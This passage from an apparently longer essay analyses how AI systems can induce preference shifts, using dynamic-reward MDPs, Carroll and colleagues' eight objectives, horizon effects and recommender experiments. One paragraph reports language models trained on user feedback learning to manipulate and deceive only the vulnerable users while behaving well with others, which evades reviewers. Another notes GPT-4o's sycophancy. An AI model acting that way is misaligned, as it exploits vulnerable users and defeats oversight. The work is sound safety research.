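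PEARL would reach a similar result in a different way. If Alice gives a salad a terrible rating one evening, the prediction error is unexpectedly large, so the system becomes less certain that she wants healthy food and more willing to offer a burger. If she rates the burger highly, retraining will shift its predictions toward burgers. It would probably keep what it had learned about her other tastes, such as her liking for spicy food. But selective forgetting wouldn't protect her resolution, because it would weaken the preference she had asked the assistant to uphold.

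Both methods go wrong because they treat her instruction as evidence about which meal she prefers. She was telling the assistant how to handle her later requests, and no choice of $\gamma$ or $\eta$ can represent that. The assistant would have to store the instruction separately, as a rule that doesn't weaken with age or when she asks for a burger.

A rule that never expired would have the opposite fault, because it would bind Alice permanently to what she wanted on the day she made it. The assistant could reduce this risk by asking her, when she sets the rule, how she wants to be able to cancel it. She might choose a day's delay, which would keep her from undoing the rule on an evening when she is tired but still let her change her mind.

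## When the AI system changes the preference it serves

A day's delay would protect Alice's rule from a decision she made on one tired evening, but not from an assistant that spent months soothing her worries until she no longer wanted the rule. Her new preference would be an induced preference, one that the AI system's own actions helped cause. It could pass every check for a genuine change of mind, because she would sincerely stand by it.

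### A reward function that can change

Reinforcement learning usually describes a task as a Markov decision process (MDP). This consists of a set of situations called states, a set of actions, the probability that each action leads from one state to another, and a fixed reward function. Carroll and colleagues extend this to a Dynamic Reward MDP (DR-MDP), in which the person's reward function can change too. They write $\theta$ for her cognitive state, which covers anything that affects how she judges the system's actions, including her beliefs and emotions. Each $\theta$ has its own reward function, $R_\theta$. What happens next follows the probabilities

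$$\mathcal{T}(s_{t+1}, \theta_{t+1} \mid s_t, \theta_t, a_t)$$

so the system's action, $a_t$, can change both the situation and the standard by which the person judges it.

Their main example is Bob. At each step, a system can show him conspiracy theories, which makes him a believer, or do nothing, which leaves him as he was or returns him to that state. The two versions of Bob score these actions as follows:

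| | Do nothing | Show conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Bob as he is now | 10 | −100 |
| Bob as a believer | −100 | 100 |

A DR-MDP is normatively ambiguous when no policy is best by every reward function the person could come to have. Bob's case is ambiguous because he now wants the system always to do nothing, and wouldn't want it to show him conspiracy theories even if he came to believe them. If he did become a believer, he would want the system always to show him conspiracy theories, even if he later stopped believing.

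Suppose the system maximises Bob's reward as he feels it at each moment. Over $H$ steps, doing nothing yields a total reward of $10H$. Showing him conspiracy theories yields $-100$ at the first step, while he still dislikes them, and $100$ at every step after that, for a total of $100H - 200$. Doing nothing yields more over two steps (20 versus 0), but showing him conspiracy theories yields more over three (100 versus 30), and the gap grows with each further step. Recommenders trained by reinforcement learning on clicks have roughly this objective, because each click reflects what the user wants at that moment.

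This calculation counts a point for the current Bob the same as a point for the believer. If the believer's scores were a tenth as large, influence would score $10H - 110$, which is always less than $10H$. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that such comparisons are contested. Choices can't settle how to compare the two sets of scores, because they reveal only the gaps between one person's scores. Asking Bob for numbers might not help either, because he could exaggerate his dislike to block the influence, and the believer could exaggerate his enthusiasm in return.

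Even with a common scale, the system might act against wishes that never change. In another example, a person gives the system 5 points for each step it does nothing and 0 for each step it influences her. After it influences her, she gives 25 for inaction and 20 for influence, so she prefers inaction both before and after. Over three steps, the system earns 15 points if it does nothing, but $0 + 20 + 25 = 45$ if it influences her twice and then stops, because she scores everything higher after being influenced.

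One reason for the system to follow Bob's current wishes is that the believer exists only if the system creates him. Carroll and colleagues describe another case with exactly the same numbers. Diana is tired and scrolling on the couch, and an AI personal trainer can nudge her to work out. She doesn't want the nudge, but after working out she feels energised and is glad of it. Some people would side with the energised Diana, while others would find the nudge paternalistic. Because the numbers are the same in both cases, a rule that uses only the numbers can't both protect Bob and nudge Diana.

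### Serving the original preference

An AI system can have an incentive to influence someone's preferences even if, to prevent this, its developer has it learn what the person wants at the start and ignore any later change. Carroll and colleagues show this with an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy. He isn't pursuing it, but his AI assistant could motivate him to. Once he lived as a poet, he would dislike it.

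An assistant that served Derek's original ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there, although he would then score every step at −10. His preferences would change because of the life it steered him into, even though it wasn't trying to change them, and his unhappiness wouldn't count under its objective. Carroll and colleagues consider this undesirable but accept that readers may disagree. Derek said he cared more about poetry than happiness, and some people would admire an assistant that held him to that. The case against the assistant is stronger if he asks to stop and it keeps encouraging him for years.

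Serving the original preference can also cause reward lock-in, where a system keeps someone in a state that he would otherwise have left. If Bob already believes conspiracy theories when the developer learns his preferences, the system will keep showing them to him. If he stops believing them for some other reason, it will try to restore his belief. Similarly, if a therapy chatbot learns its goals from a user, Charlie, while he still endorses his unhealthy patterns of thought, it might encourage those patterns when he would otherwise have come to question them.

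Retraining the reward model or giving more weight to recent feedback may not help Bob, because a believer will ask for more of the same. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) uses the term "preference laundering" for a commercial or political version of this problem, in which a system gradually moves people towards preferences that are valuable to someone else and then appears to be serving those people's own wishes.

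### Eight objectives compared

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives, which differ mainly in which version of the person judges the system's actions. The table shows what the best policy under each would do to Bob, who isn't yet a believer, and to Derek, who isn't yet a poet. Bob's real-time result assumes a horizon of more than two steps.

| Objective | Who judges each action | Bob | Derek |
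|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person as he is at that step | Make him a believer | Leave him alone |
| Final reward | The person as he is at the end | Make him a believer | Encourage him until the last step, then stop |
| Initial reward | The person as he was at the start | Leave him alone | Encourage him throughout |
| Natural-shifts reward | The person as he would have been by that step without the system | Leave him alone | Encourage him throughout |
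| Constrained real-time reward | The person as he is at that step, with any policy that alters how his reward function develops ruled out | Leave him alone | Leave him alone |
| Myopic reward | The person as he is at that step, with no regard for later steps | Leave him alone | Encourage him throughout |
| Privileged reward | One reward function that the designer considers correct | Depends on the choice | Depends on the choice |
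| Pareto rule | Every reward function he could come to have, each with a veto | Leave him alone | Leave him alone |

Final reward gives a system the most freedom to influence people. In Bob's case it favours influence even over a single step, because the believer he becomes would look back and score the influence at 100, while an uninfluenced Bob would score inaction at only 10. The usual argument for this objective is that people understand their lives better in retrospect, which is also why hindsight feedback can be useful, but that argument holds only if the system hasn't shaped the retrospective judgement.

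Carroll and colleagues liken standard RLHF to final reward, because labellers judge an answer after reading it, when it may already have influenced them. If a step is a whole reply instead of a word or part of a word, they find RLHF closer to myopic reward. These comparisons are loose, because most training methods pool feedback from many people in many states of mind.

Natural-shifts reward avoids lock-in by letting the standard change as the person would have changed anyway. It still pushes Derek into poetry, because he would have kept his ambition without the assistant. It also doesn't reward helping someone develop in ways he wouldn't have managed alone. The constrained objective prevents influence, but in most of the examples it permits only inaction. It would also stop a tutor from giving a student a love of mathematics that she wouldn't otherwise have developed, even if she had asked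 for it.

Privileged reward is the closest of the eight to serving a considered preference. The designer picks the reward function that the person would have with better information or fewer biases, and uses it throughout. This seems promising for Bob if conspiracy theories have misinformed him, since most definitions of a considered preference would then discount his judgement while he believes them. Derek's case is harder because he already accepts that poetry may not make him happy. If his ambition is his considered preference, an assistant that serves it will turn him into someone who no longer has that preference. Identifying his considered preference correctly wouldn't settle whether the assistant should keep serving it after he changes.

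Once a designer has chosen an objective, they can always rewrite the problem as an ordinary MDP by including the person's history in the state, but the mathematics doesn't help them choose the objective.

### Giving every possible self a veto

The Pareto rule is Carroll and colleagues' own attempt to approve only influence that is clearly good. Let $EU_\theta(\pi)$ be the total reward that the person in state $\theta$ expects from policy $\pi$, and let $\pi_{\text{noop}}$ be the policy of doing nothing. A policy is unambiguously desirable if

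$$EU_\theta(\pi) \geq EU_\theta(\pi_{\text{noop}}) \quad \text{for all } \theta \in \Theta$$

where $\Theta$ contains every state the person could reach. Among the policies that pass, the rule selects one that can't be improved for any $\theta$ without making it worse for another.

The rule works well for Taylor, who can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. Either career would lead Taylor to prefer it to the other, so the case is normatively ambiguous. But the future cook, the future teacher and the present Taylor all agree that staying undecided is worst. The rule therefore permits an assistant to encourage either career, and doesn't require anyone to compare the cook's satisfaction with the teacher's.

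Kanwal and Tran (2026) object in *Constructive Alignment* that inaction always passes the test, so the rule would often recommend it in practice. The first claim is not strictly true, since the rule rejects inaction whenever every reachable self favours something else, as Taylor's do. But the prediction is reasonable for real systems, where a person could reach many states and any one of them can block a policy.

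Some of those vetoes are hard to defend. Suppose the system could also teach Bob to check sources, and Bob would welcome the lesson. The rule forbids the lesson if the believer he could become would object, even though only the system could turn him into that believer. The designer could solve this by excluding states that only manipulation could produce, but would then have to define manipulation, which the rule was meant to avoid.

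### Why the horizon is not a solution

Making systems plan less far ahead prevents some influence. Influencing Bob, for example, increases total reward only after three steps. If changing someone's mind takes ten conversations, a system trained on single conversations can't learn to do it deliberately. A short horizon also leaves less time for later gains from influence to make up for the reward lost at first. Carroll and colleagues prove a general version of this for simple settings with one irreversible change. If the average reward available after the change is higher than any available without it, a system that maximises real-time reward over a long enough horizon will always bring it about.

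A system with a short planning horizon can also overlook the later harm of influencing users. In their clickbait example, a misleading headline gets more engagement immediately but disillusions the user, who then values later recommendations less. A system that considers only the next click will choose the headline, while one that plans further ahead will usually avoid it. They note that avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons.

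One example shows both effects. Influence earns -10 points at each of the first two steps, then 9, 8, 7 and so on, eventually becoming negative. Doing nothing earns 1 point per step.

| Steps considered | Total from influence | Total from doing nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 | 5 |
| 6 | 10 | 6 |
| 15 | 19 | 15 |
| 16 | 15 | 16 |

A system with a horizon of between 6 and 15 steps will influence the person, while one with a shorter or longer horizon will not. A designer who knew these thresholds could choose a safe horizon, but a real service can influence people in many ways, each with its own thresholds. A platform that lengthened its system's horizon to get rid of clickbait might give the system an incentive to encourage compulsive use.

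It can be hard to tell how far ahead a system is planning. A recommender that picks the video with the highest predicted watch time for the whole session bases its predictions on records of what happened after earlier choices, including later recommendations, even though it seems to make one choice at a time. Carroll and colleagues argue that if a company repeatedly deploys such a system and retrains it on the results, the system will approach the policy that long-horizon training would have found. This requires accurate predictions and a fairly stable environment, so real recommenders may fall well short of that policy.

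### Experiments on induced preferences

Bob and Derek are invented, and their examples can't show how often real systems change what people want. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, proposed a way to predict such changes before a platform deploys a new recommender:

1. Train a neural network on records of what users saw and chose. The network estimates each user's current preferences, and an assumed rule of choice converts them into predicted clicks, which the researchers can compare with real ones.
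2. Simulate how the same users would respond to the new recommender, adding each simulated choice to their history so that the estimated preferences keep developing.
3. Compare the simulated preferences with a path of development that the designer considers safe.

If $u_t$ lists a user's tastes at time $t$ and $x_t$ lists the features of the item she chooses, multiplying them gives the item's value to her. The researchers measure how far a recommender, $\pi$, departs from the safe path by

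$$D = \sum_t \mathbb{E}\left[x_t^\top u_t^{\pi} - x_t^\top u_t^{\text{safe}}\right]$$

Suppose a recommender raises a user's taste for celebrity gossip to 0.9, when it would have been 0.4 on the safe path. Each gossip item she picks then adds 0.5 to $D$. $D$ is designed to detect changes that make people easier to satisfy. A change that left her enjoying the chosen items less would lower $D$, so the measure wouldn't flag it.

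The simplest safe path for a user's tastes is no change at all, but using that as the standard penalises every change of mind. The researchers preferred to estimate how her tastes would develop if she saw random recommendations, which approximates having no recommender.

The researchers tested the method on simulated users whose preferences changed according to a model from earlier research. The network predicted these changes almost as well as a method that knew the true model. A recommender trained by reinforcement learning drove users' preferences towards a single point, and a myopic one did so less strongly. With random recommendations, preferences stayed more spread out and drifted in the opposite direction. By their measure, the reinforcement-learning recommender was 35% worse than the myopic one, which was 40% worse than a recommender trained with a penalty for unsafe shifts.

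That last comparison mainly shows that the penalty worked as intended, because the researchers trained the penalised recommender to stay close to the safe path. It doesn't show that real users would be better off with it. The experiment is more useful as evidence that past records can be used to predict an induced shift, though the simulation made this easier by giving the method a known rule of choice. In 2022, the researchers said that nobody had measured how much manipulative influence on preferences occurs in practice.

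Field experiments have found that platforms can change people's moods and attitudes. Kanwal and Tran cite one in which altering the feeds of 689,003 Facebook users changed the emotions they expressed. In another, people who lost access to Facebook before the 2018 US election became less politically polarised and reported greater wellbeing. Neither experiment shows that a recommender shifted people's preferences because the new preferences were easier to satisfy.

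*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams and Carroll, 2024) looks for this kind of incentive in language models. The researchers trained models with reinforcement learning on feedback from simulated users, in settings that resembled ordinary use. The models reliably learned extreme ways of gaming the feedback, including manipulation and deception. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable to such tactics, the models learned to identify and target those users while behaving appropriately with everyone else.

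Targeting vulnerable users makes the problem hard to find. If 2% of conversations involve a vulnerable user, a reviewer who reads 50 at random has a 36% chance of seeing none of them. Average satisfaction would also be high, since the vulnerable users are satisfied too. But the users were simulated. A model can also get a thumbs-up by exploiting a user's weakness without changing what she wants, so the result is better evidence of manipulation than of induced preferences.

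Later evidence suggests that both parts of the concern are realistic, but it doesn't show how often they occur together. The GPT-4o update of April 2025 showed that a deployed assistant can become sycophantic after its developer adds users' ratings to the reward. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reports that a range of laboratory studies measured changes in people's beliefs after they interacted with AI systems. People who interact for longer and in more personal ways are more likely to find the content persuasive. It also warns that training on user feedback could make AI systems more persuasive. The laboratory studies mostly concern beliefs, and a lasting change in what someone values would be harder to detect and to attribute to an assistant.

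### What counts as doing nothing

An observer can call a preference induced only by comparing it with what the person would have wanted otherwise. In a DR-MDP, a policy influences someone's reward function if it changes how likely that function is to develop in particular ways, compared with a policy of doing nothing. Natural-shifts reward, constrained real-time reward and the Pareto rule all depend on this comparison.

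Researchers have used several stand-ins for a feed doing nothing, including a chronological feed, random recommendations and no platform at all. The choice can change the conclusion. Someone who follows only furious political accounts will see more anger in a chronological feed than in a random one, so the same ranking could appear to calm her compared with the first but provoke her compared with the second. In their clickbait example, Carroll and colleagues treat showing ordinary news as inaction because a recommender based on upvotes would probably show it, but they admit that this is somewhat arbitrary.

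The comparison is no easier for an assistant. If someone asks whether her chest pain is serious and the assistant stays silent, she may put off seeing a doctor, or ask on a forum and be frightened by the replies. What people would come to want without AI systems also depends on advertisers, friends and whatever else competes for their attention, so there is no strong reason to treat it as the standard for a good life.

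A baseline is still useful if it serves only to detect change. A developer could compare users' stated goals under two versions of an assistant and investigate any that diverge. The definition of influence covers accidental and beneficial changes as well as manipulation, so a difference between the groups doesn't prove that the assistant did anything wrong.

### Influence that people want

Teaching and therapy are supposed to change people. A student may ask a tutor to help her enjoy a subject she finds dull, and Charlie may go to a therapy chatbot because he wants to change how he thinks. Kanwal and Tran point out that schools deliberately cultivate fairness and self-control, and that public health services try to change people's preferences about smoking. A system that avoided all influence would be useless for these purposes, so several writers have tried to define which kinds of influence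 are legitimate.

As Carroll and colleagues report, L. A. Paul and Cass Sunstein (2019) consider a nudge legitimate if the person judges afterwards that it left her better off. That test would allow turning Bob into a believer. Richard Pettigrew (2022) objects that manipulation can produce this judgement, and proposes that the person should judge the nudge beneficial both before and after it, which protects Bob. His test might still allow the trainer to nudge Diana, because it asks for an overall judgement that gives some weight to what she values at other times, not just to her mood on the couch. The Pareto rule extends the same idea to a whole series of actions, and to states the person may never reach.

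Requiring approval beforehand works less well for people who can't yet see why a change would be good. Charlie's way of thinking may itself lead him to reject the suggestion that it is unhealthy. A therapist would normally get his agreement to a general aim and work towards it at his pace, giving him many chances to object.

Another approach is to judge influence by how it works. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) contrasts persuasion by reasons that a person can consciously evaluate with manipulation, which often hides the influencer's intentions or exploits weaknesses in the person's judgement. This approach is more practical than the eight objectives because an auditor can look for hidden aims and omitted facts without deciding which version of Bob is right. But the distinction isn't always clear. A good tutor uses warmth as well as reasons, and an assistant could openly say only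 true things but choose the ones it has learned a particular person can't resist.

Kanwal and Tran would let a system pursue a person's wellbeing only within limits on how it may change her. One limit concerns conflict among four layers of preference, which are immediate wants, practical goals, identity and values. If $D_{\text{coh}}$ measures how much these layers disagree at time $t$, given her preferences $\theta_t$ and her situation $s_t$, the system must satisfy

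$$\sum_{t=0}^{T} \gamma^t D_{\text{coh}}(\theta_t, s_t) \leq \varepsilon_{\text{coh}}$$

where $\gamma$ can discount distant conflict and $\varepsilon_{\text{coh}}$ is the amount of conflict allowed. Another limit concerns how much the person would regret the whole course of events, judged from her preferences at the end.

These limits would catch a feed that keeps someone scrolling against her own values, but they could miss deeper changes. A system can reduce conflict by weakening someone's values instead of helping her live up to them, as Alice's assistant would by soothing her, and Alice wouldn't regret it at the end. Bob the believer might pass both tests as well. Kanwal and Tran also want to restrict how far a system may shift someone's preferences and beliefs, and catching these cases would depend mostly on that restriction. They present the framework as a sketch and leave open how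 to measure the layers or set the tolerances.

People could also state directly how they are willing to be changed. Carroll and colleagues note that a DR-MDP can represent such wishes only indirectly, because its reward functions score actions and situations, not changes from one reward function to another. They suggest extending it so that a person can approve or reject those changes. Charlie could then ask the chatbot to help him stop expecting disaster but to leave his religious beliefs alone. He would give that permission before knowing what the therapy was like, so he would need to be able to revise it. By then the chatbot might have influenced what he wants, which is a good reason for someone else to ask him about any revisions.
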